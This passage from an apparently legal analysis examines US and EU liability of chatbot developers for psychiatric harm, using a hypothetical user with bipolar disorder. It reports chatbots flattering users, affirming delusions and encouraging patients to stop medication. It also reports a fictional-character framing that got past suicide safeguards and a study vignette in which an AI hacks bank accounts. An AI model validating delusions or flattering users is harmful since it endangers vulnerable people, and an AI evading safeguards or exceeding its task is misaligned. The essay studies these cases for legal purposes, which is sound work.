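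California's trial courts have not been consistent. In *Argast v. Uber Technologies* (2023), a judge tentatively ruled that alleging the Uber app is a product was enough for the claim to proceed. That same year, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who manages the state's coordinated suits over social media addiction, dismissed the product liability claims but kept the negligence claim. She recounted this in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). Trial court rulings are not precedents in California, so Judge Schulman could rule either way on ChatGPT. If he followed Judge Kuhl, the claimants would lose the rule that makes a manufacturer justify its design, but they could still argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly.

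Users who suffer psychiatric harm but no bodily injury face another obstacle in some states. Mondaq reported that a federal court in New York dismissed claims of addiction to online platforms because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. A suicide or suicide attempt would satisfy that rule more easily than a manic episode.

### The free speech defense

Developers also argue that the First Amendment bars these claims even if a chatbot is a product. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reported that Character Technologies compared its case with one against Ozzy Osbourne over the song "Suicide Solution". In that case, McCollum v. CBS (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old with emotional problems sued after he spent an evening listening to Osbourne's music and then died by suicide. A California appeal court held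 that the First Amendment protected the songs, which did not incite imminent lawless action.

Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had been allowed to challenge a law restricting its customers, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. Video games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas, and the company had likened its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were alike in that respect. She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which raised the possibility that no human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves content decisions to a language model.

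The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, disputed this in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that developers make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune a model, and that the output reflects those decisions. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, criticized the First Amendment analysis as confused and suggested that the words "at this stage" left the defendants room to try again later. They had little chance to do so, because Judge Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025 (Rinkerman, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, 2026) and the parties settled six months later.

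A finding that chatbot output is speech would not end every claim, because the law has long allowed damages for some harmful speech, such as defamation. A Delaware Superior Court judge let a defamation claim over false statements by Google's AI tools go forward in *Starbuck v. Google* (2026). Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge took no position on that question. Damages for careless advice that worsens an illness would be a larger step. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in the Florida State University shooting suit, and in October the widow suing it replied that the defense could not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

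### Design, content and Section 230

Section 230, which OpenAI invoked in Raine, protects a company only as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The leading case on its limits is Lemmon v. Snap (2021). Snapchat, a messaging app, had a filter that let users show their speed on a photo or video. Two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car crashed at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Parents of two of the three alleged that Snap knew many users believed the app would reward them for reaching that speed.

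The Ninth Circuit let the parents' negligent design claim proceed because they were suing Snap as the maker of a product, and Snap could have made the app safer without monitoring or changing users' messages. The filter was also Snap's own creation, not information from someone else. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

Judge Kuhl drew a similar line in the social media cases. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), she ruled that experts could testify about platform design, but that a company's decision to allow certain content could not be the basis of negligence. When Meta raised Section 230 again in one plaintiff's case, the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2026) found that Meta had offered no new argument or authority.

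A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity because its own system composes the replies. A March 2026 ruling supports this view. The court in Bouck refused Meta this defense because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of advertisements (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). That month, another court accepted the defense in Suddeth, where the complaint was about algorithms that amplified the ads. The Bouck plaintiffs still lost in June, when federal securities law blocked their claims. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also found courts more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least in early motions.

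A developer would find it awkward to rely on both Section 230 and the First Amendment. It would have to say that the information came from someone else to use Section 230, while the First Amendment argument FIRE proposes would have it say that the output expresses the developer's own choices.

The line between design and content also complicates the proof of causation. The features least like speech, such as constant availability or long-term memory, may be the hardest to connect to one person's relapse. Maya might have become manic even if the chatbot had been unavailable after midnight. The replies that affirmed her mission and supported her complaints about medication are much easier to connect to her decline, but they are also the part of the product most like speech. Her lawyer has to identify a wrong that caused the harm and that these defenses do not defeat. Training a model to agree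 with its users may qualify, if experts can show how the training produced the replies she received.

### The European Union's new rules

EU legislation has settled several points that American courts are still debating. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products, so the new rules will not cover the GPT-4o conversations behind the current suits. They could cover a later model, or an existing one after a substantial modification, because the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as new.

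The directive defines software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. The preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book, so a developer might still argue that a harmful reply is only information. That argument looks weaker than in the United States because the system that generates the reply is clearly a product under the directive.

A person can claim for medically recognized damage to psychological health as well as for death and bodily injury. The mania that put Maya in the hospital would count, even without physical injury, if medical evidence established it. Any pre-existing illness would still be relevant to whether the chatbot caused the damage.

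A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The standard is objective, as in California's consumer expectations test, but courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, and the specific needs of the group it is intended for. Courts would find it easier to judge a chatbot by the needs of distressed users if it were sold for emotional support than if it were a general assistant.

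The changes to the rules of proof are at least as important. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that include protection for trade secrets. A former user could ask for safety tests, records of model changes and her own conversation data. American litigants already have broad access to each other's documents before trial, but claimants in much of continental Europe do not.

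Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving defect, damage and the causal link, and then eases it through presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
- The court presumes causation if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
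- The court presumes defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In Maya's case, the presumption about typical damage might apply if medical evidence showed that mania is a typical result of a chatbot's affirming grandiose beliefs. The developer would answer that mania is also a typical result of stopping medication, but because of the presumption, it would have to prove that Maya would have stopped hers even without the conversations.

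The presumption for complex cases could matter most in countries with demanding standards of proof. German civil courts, for instance, ordinarily require the judge to be convinced of a fact, a higher standard than more probable than not. The preamble lists having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty, but a claimant still needs medical evidence about her own illness.

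Among other defenses, developers can argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law has removed that defense, which the directive permits in some cases. They cannot exclude liability by contract, so a "sole risk" clause like the one OpenAI cited in Raine would not defeat a claim under the directive.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act of 1989. If a state is late, claimants generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national judges would have to interpret existing statutes in line with it as far as possible. The European Commission has abandoned a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier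 to prove, so negligence remains a matter for national law.

These rules do not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software supplied without a physical object. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, is reviewing the law.

The comparison that a court has to make under each theory is set out below.

| Theory | The wrong | The comparison | Place of the user's vulnerability | Main defenses |
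|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Conduct without reasonable care | The same user if the developer had acted carefully | What the developer knew or should have known about her or users like her | No duty; reasonable care; same outcome anyway |
| Design defect: consumer expectations | A product less safe than ordinary users expect | A chatbot that met those expectations | Foreseeable use by people who are ill | Not a product; too technical for this test; speech |
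| Design defect: risks and benefits | A design whose risks outweigh its benefits | A chatbot without the harmful feature, or with a safer one | Number of users at risk and severity of harm | Not a product; benefits outweigh risks; speech |
| Failure to warn | No adequate warning of a known or knowable risk | The same chatbot with a proper warning | Whether she, or someone close to her, would have acted on it | Obvious or unknowable risk; she would have ignored it |
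| EU directive | A product without the safety people are entitled to expect | A chatbot with that safety, with presumptions that may help the claimant | Foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users | Rebuttal of presumptions; undiscoverable defect |

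## Duties of care a developer could reasonably bear

A negligence claim requires that the developer owed the user a duty of care, whereas a strict liability claim depends on the state of the product. The scope of that duty also affects causation, since the jury compares what happened with what would have happened had the developer met its duty. If the developer's only duty is to give users a suicide hotline number, Maya has no case, because she was manic, not suicidal, and the number would not have kept her on her medication. If the developer must also take care that its chatbot does not encourage patients to abandon treatment, her case may be strong.

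### How a California court finds a duty

California law presumes a duty of care. Section 1714 of the Civil Code, enacted in 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and the Supreme Court of California made that section the starting point for negligence cases in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland, a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment, severed tendons and nerves in his hand when a cracked faucet handle broke. Christian had known about the crack for two weeks and had not told him. Under the older law a host owed a social guest very little, but the court dropped that rule and held that judges should make exceptions to ordinary care only where public policy clearly supports them.

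A judge deciding whether an exception is justified weighs how foreseeable the harm was, how certain the claimant's injury is, how closely the conduct is connected to the injury, and how blameworthy the conduct was. The judge also considers the prevention of future harm, the burden that a duty would place on the defendant and the community, and the availability and cost of insurance. A chatbot developer would have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, since OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning each week. The developer would have stronger arguments about the burden of a duty and the closeness of the connection.

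The presumption covers risks that a person creates, but it does not oblige anyone to rescue a stranger. In Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court (2018), a case about a student attacked by a classmate, the California Supreme Court repeated that someone who did not create a danger has no duty to protect others from it unless a special relationship exists (Church Law & Tax, *Court Ruled a University Has a Duty to Protect Others*). In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), the court added that the Rowland factors can limit a duty to protect but cannot create one.

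Much therefore depends on whether a harmful reply is a risk the developer created or a danger it failed to avert. Words can create a risk, as in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court treated the broadcast as the station's own dangerous conduct. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers had given glowing references to a school administrator accused of sexual misconduct, who allegedly went on to assault a student at his next school. Applying ordinary duty principles, the court held that former employers must not misrepresent a person's character where this creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury. It did not impose the same liability for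 staying silent.

Maya's lawyer can call the replies that affirmed her mission and supported her complaints about medication a created risk, because they are the developer's own output. The failure to alert her psychiatrist is a failure to rescue. In California, a developer can't answer the created-risk claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 has barred that defense since January 1, 2026, although developers may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

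To hold the developer liable for failing to rescue her, Maya would need to show that they had a special relationship. Courts usually find one where one side depends on the other for protection and the other has some control over the situation. Hospitals have one with their patients, and the Regents ruling recognized one between universities and students during classroom activities. A person who confides in a chatbot every night may come to depend on it, and the developer controls how it replies. But the developer cannot see or physically protect her, and its hundreds of millions of users are far from the limited community of students the court had in mind. Maya would have a stronger case against the developer of a companion app sold to lonely subscribers than against the developer of a general assistant.

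A developer can also take on a duty voluntarily. Someone who undertakes to protect another person must do so with reasonable care, and is liable if carelessness increases the danger or if the person comes to harm by relying on the promise. Joshua Enneking's mother has the clearest claim of this kind, because she alleges that ChatGPT told him a human would escalate his messages to the police. A developer that scans for signs of distress without telling users that anyone will help has promised much less. Courts have reason to be careful here, because punishing companies for trying to detect distress would discourage them from trying.

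In Florida, Judge Conway held that Megan Garcia had adequately alleged a duty to reduce the risk. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as saying the complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants were aware of the dangers. Character Technologies had argued that Garcia alleged no recognizable legal duty, according to an excerpt from its motion in a George Mason University (2026) presentation. Florida courts ask whether a defendant's conduct created a foreseeable zone of risk, a test that gives foreseeability more weight than California does in suicide cases.

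### The precedent against a duty

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), decided by the Supreme Court of California, is OpenAI's best precedent in the state. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who had been depressed on and off for years, sought counseling from pastors at his church. He attempted suicide in March 1979 and, while in the hospital, told two of the pastors he was sorry he had survived. He died by suicide on April 1. His parents sued the church and four pastors, arguing that counselors without a therapist's license must refer a suicidal person to a professional.

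Five of the seven justices held that the pastors owed no such duty. California courts had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals and psychiatrists treating a patient, and "mere foreseeability of the harm" did not create a special relationship. The majority feared that a duty to refer would stifle volunteer and religious counseling, and that people in distress would stop confiding in anyone if they thought they could be involuntarily committed as a result.

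The majority also found the connection between the pastors' conduct and the death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, the pastors had encouraged or arranged many of those visits, and his parents had rejected advice to have him hospitalized. A developer can use this reasoning to argue that a user's medical history weighs against a duty, and a judge could accept that argument before any jury considered causation. Justice Marcus Kaufman, joined by Justice Allen Broussard, objected that the majority had confused duty with proximate cause.

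Nally's parents lost a claim about what his counselors failed to do. They had alleged that the pastors discouraged him from seeking psychiatric help, but the evidence indicated the opposite. The chatbot suits allege that replies validated delusions or suicidal thoughts, which is closer to Weirum, where the defendant created the risk. The Nally majority also wanted to protect free help from volunteers and doubted that a secular court could set standards for religious counseling. Those concerns apply less well to a commercial product.

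A footnote in the opinion leaves open whether unlicensed counselors who "hold themselves out as professionals" can be liable. The Shamblins' suit may fit this exception because, according to McGuireWoods (2025), it alleges that ChatGPT in effect practices psychotherapy without a license by using clinical empathy. However, Grace Community Church had a counselors' guide that listed suicide, mania and schizophrenia among the problems its pastors could handle, and the majority still did not think the pastors presented themselves as professionals. OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant, so it would have an easier argument than the church did. Character Technologies would not have that advantage, because Garcia alleged that its app offered a character who claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist.

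Kaufman would have recognized a minimal duty to advise a suicidal person to get medical care, and he agreed with the result only because the pastors had given that advice. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in Raine would be good evidence that it met such a duty, although the family alleges that other replies undermined those referrals.

### The precedent for a duty

The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) is the most helpful decision for claimants. Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar, and the head of psychiatry ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months after disclosing his plan.

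In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In 1983 the court described this as two duties, one to use professional skill in predicting the danger and one to use reasonable care in protecting the victim. A developer's safeguards have the same two parts, detecting that a user is in crisis and deciding what to do next.

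Psychiatric associations argued in Tarasoff that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction was difficult but called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It also reasoned that a therapist could warn a potential victim on much weaker evidence than the state needed to commit a person as a mentally disordered sex offender. Commitment required proof of dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt because locking someone up is so drastic.

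Tarasoff does not fit Maya's case well. The duty it established arises from the relationship between therapist and patient, and it protects other people from the patient. In Bellah v. Greenson (1978), an appeal court refused to extend this duty to require a psychiatrist to tell parents that their daughter was suicidal. According to Law360, OpenAI is relying on the duty's limits in the Florida State University case, saying it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting.

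A therapist who fails to warn, as in Tarasoff, has only stayed silent about someone else's plan, whereas the chatbot's own replies are part of what allegedly made Maya worse. Her claim about those replies therefore does not need a special relationship. Tarasoff is more useful to her on the question of knowledge. She told the chatbot that she had bipolar disorder, and the court's reasoning suggests that a developer cannot ignore such information merely because it predicts harm imperfectly. Chatbot makers have no established profession to set the standard, so a jury would have to judge the developer's response to that information by what a reasonable developer could do.

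### Precautions and the evidence for them

*Testing on simulated vulnerable users.* A developer can have one model play a person who is becoming delusional and then grade another model's replies. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) ran eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user's beliefs grew steadily more extreme. In about 40 percent of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or tried to steer the user to safety. The models did worse when the danger was implied, as it would be with Maya's complaints about her medication.

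Testing a model on simulated users costs little compared with training it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company acknowledged that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release and that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The main limitation of these tests is that nobody has shown how well a model's score predicts harm to real patients.

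*Not affirming delusions.* The largest set of results comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, and judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. On an automated test, the update behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. These figures are strong evidence that a developer can change how its model responds to delusions. They are weaker evidence that users benefit, because OpenAI measured replies rather than users' health, and its clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

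A duty not to confirm a user's claim is easier to meet than a duty to diagnose the user. A developer can object that its model cannot distinguish a delusion from an unusual truth, since some people really are being stalked and many have religious beliefs that a stranger might find odd. But a chatbot does not have to make that distinction to avoid confirming a claim. If a user believes she has a special mission, for example, the chatbot can avoid telling her that the mission is real without telling her that it is imaginary.

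*Not encouraging self-harm.* The same OpenAI report found 52 percent fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm than with GPT-4o. Few people would argue for a right to encourage suicide, so the dispute is about how broadly the model should refuse. Many people who want to talk about suicidal feelings have no immediate plan, and a chatbot that ends every such conversation may leave them more isolated. Novelists and students also write about suicide, which is why Adam Raine's explanation that he was "building a character" could get past the safeguards.

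*Referring users to crisis help.* Displaying a hotline number costs almost nothing, and there is some experimental evidence that its presentation matters. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomly assigned users of Koko, a peer-support app, to receive either an ordinary referral or one with a short exercise addressing their reasons for not calling. Among those who answered a follow-up question, the exercise was associated with a 23 percent increase in the use of crisis services. Only about a fifth of the people in crisis had said they were very likely to use the referral, and a common reason for reluctance was that they just wanted to chat by text. A chatbot already lets them do that, so a repeated hotline message may do little for a user like Adam.

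One possible duty is to limit long sessions or memory. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. By October it reported more than 95 percent reliability in long conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta, Agnew et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found that messages in which the chatbot professed to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The participants were self-selected, and long conversations may result from delusions as well as cause them.

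In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) identify the lack of a natural end to relationships with AI companions as a related problem. Users of the companion app Replika have described guilt at the thought of abandoning their companions, so a sudden cutoff could itself cause distress. Removing memory also has a drawback, because a chatbot that forgets Maya's diagnosis overnight cannot take it into account the next evening.

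A developer could warn users at little cost, but a warning is likely to help only users who are still well enough to act on it.

A developer could collect reports of psychiatric harm, just as drug manufacturers must collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. The GPT-4o episode suggests that this would work for sudden, widespread changes, because within days users' complaints revealed a problem that the company's tests had missed. Slow harm to a few people would be harder to see. Reports would also be weak evidence of cause, since many people who use chatbots would have become ill anyway.

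Escalating to a human is the most intrusive precaution, and the one for which companies have published the least evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls under which trained reviewers may look at signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations and alert the parents. A month earlier it had said that it was not referring adults' self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for their privacy. After *Bellah*, even a psychiatrist has no general duty to tell an adult patient's family that the patient is suicidal, so claimants would be asking a court to impose a stricter duty on a software company than on a doctor. Whether escalation is sensible also depends on how often the system identifies distress correctly.

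### The arithmetic of detection

OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose that the same share of a million users, or 700 people, are in crisis, and that a detector has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. It would flag 630 of the people in crisis and miss 70. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,300 users, or about 9,990 people, so only about 6 percent of its flags would be right.

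Because the condition is rare, most flags would still be wrong with a somewhat better detector. To make half the flags correct at the same sensitivity, the developer would need a specificity of about 99.94 percent. Checking each flag a second time, or concentrating on users already at higher risk, raises the share of correct flags much more than a somewhat better detector does. The table assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and that its errors are independent. It also assumes, for illustration only, that 5 percent of users who disclose a relevant diagnosis are in crisis.

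| Group and method | Users in crisis | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 users, one check | 700 | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 users, two checks | 700 | 567 | 100 | 85% |
| 10,000 users who disclosed a diagnosis, one check | 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |

Real checks are not independent. A horror writer's chapter that fools one detector will often fool the next, so the second row is a best case, and it leaves 133 people undetected. Human review of the flags would help, but at ten minutes each, the 10,623 flags in the first row would take about 1,770 hours a week. A service with 800 million weekly users would need some 35,000 full-time reviewers to read the private conversations of people who are mostly well.

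A flag that is wrong 94 percent of the time can still justify a mild response. If the chatbot agrees less readily, asks how the user is sleeping or mentions a crisis line, the 9,990 people flagged in error lose very little. Sending the police to their homes would be indefensible, and alerting their relatives would be nearly as bad. In Tarasoff, the court likewise required far less certainty for a warning than for confinement. On these numbers, a court could reasonably expect developers to adjust their replies on weak evidence but to have strong evidence before involving other people.

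The arithmetic also bears on what a developer knew. OpenAI can fairly say that it learns little about a user from one flagged message. It would learn more from the 377 flagged messages that the Raines allege, even though one misunderstanding could produce many flags. Maya's disclosure of her diagnosis also adds to what the developer knew, which moves her from the first row of the table toward the third.

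### Companion chatbot laws

Legislatures have begun to set minimum requirements. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 5, 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind them at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

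Under California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report their number of crisis referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law adds to existing duties, so complying with it does not by itself defeat a negligence claim.

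Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws in 2026. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and allow private suits. Illinois instead prohibited companies, in August 2025, from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The Illinois rule addresses the gap left by the Nally footnote because it applies to services presented as treatment.

Claimants could plead a breach of these laws as negligence per se, as the Shamblins do with California's criminal statutes. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes carelessness if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

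These conditions limit the claims. SB 243's protocol concerns suicide and self-harm, so a user whose only injury was a manic episode could not rely on it, and Maya's lawyer would have to use the ordinary standard of care. The law also covers only chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, and OpenAI may dispute that a general assistant qualifies. Most of the conversations in the current suits took place before 2026, when the law took effect. Mathias Habib's came later, but he lived in Lebanon, and the law defines an operator as someone who offers a chatbot to users in California. Even where the presumption applies, a family would have to show that the missing safeguard would have made a difference.

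### The case against broad duties

A duty to detect the 700 users in crisis would require a developer to scan the conversations of all one million users, some of whom use a chatbot because they fear what a doctor or relative would do with the same information. The majority in Nally made this privacy argument about human counselors. It is strong against compulsory escalation but much weaker against a change in the model's behavior, which needs no human reader and reveals nothing to anyone else.

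Developers may also respond to a broad duty by excluding people with mental illness. The easiest way to reduce liability for users like Maya is to close the account of anyone who mentions bipolar disorder, and California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which prohibits businesses from discriminating on the basis of disability, might not stop every version of that policy. Users would soon learn to hide their diagnoses, and developers would lose information they need to treat those users carefully. Knox and colleagues note that conversational systems can assist autistic adolescents and people with multiple sclerosis or limited mobility, who would suffer from a blanket limit on session length. A duty tied to what happens in the conversation avoids most of this harm, because the chatbot can decline to endorse stopping medication whether or not the user has disclosed an illness.

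Some users would lose support that helps them. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 percent said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have recovered anyway. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for treatment, with 210 adults. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in those who used it, much more than in those on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, so the trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help people who are ill, but not that an unsupervised general assistant does. The result may also be partly due to these precautions, which are the ones claimants want.

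The number of suits may itself endanger the AI industry. After the Garcia ruling, Goldman warned that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish" it, although he thought early victories might give them false hope. Insurance is one of the Rowland factors, so a developer could argue that it cannot insure against an open-ended duty. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Exclusions would hurt small companies far more than OpenAI, though, and a judge might reasonably wonder whether insurers would resume coverage once the duty was clear.

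The free speech objection is strongest against the duties that otherwise look most reasonable. An order to stop a chatbot from affirming certain beliefs regulates the content of its replies, and if those replies are protected speech, a court would need a powerful justification to impose it. Duties to test a model, track complaints or alert a human restrict speech much less, but testing and tracking protect a user only if the developer then changes the replies, and alerting a human intrudes on the user's privacy. California's trial courts have so far let negligence claims past this objection at an early stage. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court allowed the negligence claim against the social media companies to proceed, holding that neither the First Amendment nor federal immunity barred it.

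## The but-for test applied to a conversation

Once a judge has decided what duty the developer owed the user, the jury must decide what would have happened if the developer had met it. Under the usual but-for test, a breach is a factual cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without the breach.

The but-for test compares what happened to the user with what would have happened had she used the same service without the wrongful conduct. The most common error is to compare her life with a chatbot to her life without one. *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) sets out four steps. The jury identifies the injury, identifies the careless conduct, imagines the same events with only that conduct corrected, and only enough to make it lawful, and decides whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, for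 example, jurors imagine the same car arriving at a safe speed rather than no car at all.

California's standard instruction works the same way. Under the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the "conduct" that jurors imagine had not happened is the culpable act, such as negligence or a product defect, and not every event that led to the harm. The notes give the example of an alarm clock that fails to go off, so that the claimant reaches the scene of an accident later than usual. A user's decision to open the app on a particular night is likewise not the "conduct" being tested.

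Jurors may find the but-for test hard to apply. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants a story in which a user asked an AI system to make money and the system hacked bank accounts to do it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants put the likelihood of the losses at 16 without the AI and 38 without the user. The first estimate removes the AI altogether, a comparison jurors have to avoid. In another version, where the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as much more of a cause than the AI, yet their but-for estimates of the losses without each did not reliably differ. The participants were online volunteers judging a theft, and a judge's instructions might keep real jurors closer to the test.

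Pleadings can lead to the same error. In hers, for example, Emily Lyons blames Stein-Erik Soelberg's whole "relationship" with ChatGPT, including the parts that breached no duty.

### Three comparisons for Maya

Without any chatbot, Maya would probably have kept taking her medication, as she had for four years. This comparison makes causation look easy to prove, but it holds the developer responsible for every effect of the service. Eight weeks of late nights may have deprived her of sleep, which can help bring on mania, but a carefully built chatbot might have kept her up just as late.

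In the second comparison, the late nights continue and the chatbot still affirms her mission, but it never supports her complaints about the medication. She might have stopped taking it anyway, because the complaints were hers to begin with and people who are becoming manic often see no need for treatment. But she had taken the pills for four years, which suggests she would have continued. This is a close question. Causation becomes easier to prove if her lawyer can show that affirming the mission was also wrongful, because the jury then leaves those replies out of the comparison too.

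The third chatbot also urges her to call her psychiatrist before changing anything, which gives her another chance of staying well. The jury can use this comparison only if the developer had a duty to refer her, because jurors imagine the developer's conduct corrected only as far as the law requires. They would also have to believe that she would have called and that the psychiatrist, who had not followed up on her missed appointments, would have responded.

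The invented figures below show how the result can change while the facts stay the same.

| Comparison | Chance that Maya becomes manic at that time anyway | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 20% | Cause proved, but on the wrong comparison |
| Same chatbot, without support for stopping medication | 55% | Cause not proved |
| Same chatbot, without that support and with a referral to her psychiatrist | 35% | Cause proved, if there was a duty to refer |

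In the second row, Maya recovers nothing because she falls a few percentage points short. Even 50 percent would not be enough under Bowman v. Wyatt (2010), in which a California appeal court held that a "50-50 possibility" does not prove cause.

Removing the chatbot altogether can also favor the developer unfairly. Suppose a companion app lacks the suicide protocol that California requires, and a user already in crisis attempts suicide. He might well have made the attempt without any chatbot, but with a lawful version he might have seen a crisis line and called it.

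Experts will rarely give figures this neat, and the law does not require them. Under Raven H. v. Gamette (2007), which the Judicial Council also quotes, jurors may draw on ordinary human experience, and the claimant need not rule out every other possible cause. Canadian law is similar. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's rule in Slaw's *Clements' Conundrums (Coda)* (2012), the trial judge takes a "robust and pragmatic approach", and the claimant does not need scientific proof.

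Some real claims resemble Maya's. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a suit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. Their case may be easier to prove than Maya's, because a detailed schedule gives a patient a practical means of stopping, whereas agreement only encourages her. OpenAI could answer that a patient who asks for a schedule has already decided to stop.

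### Defining the harm

Maya is suing over a specific episode, which came in a particular month and cost her a job. The chatbot's developer will say that she would have relapsed sooner or later because bipolar disorder tends to recur. That may be true, but when the jury defines the harm as this episode, at this time and of this severity, the prospect of a future relapse does not show that the same harm would have happened without the chatbot. Likewise, a driver who kills a pedestrian is a cause of the death even though the pedestrian would have died eventually.

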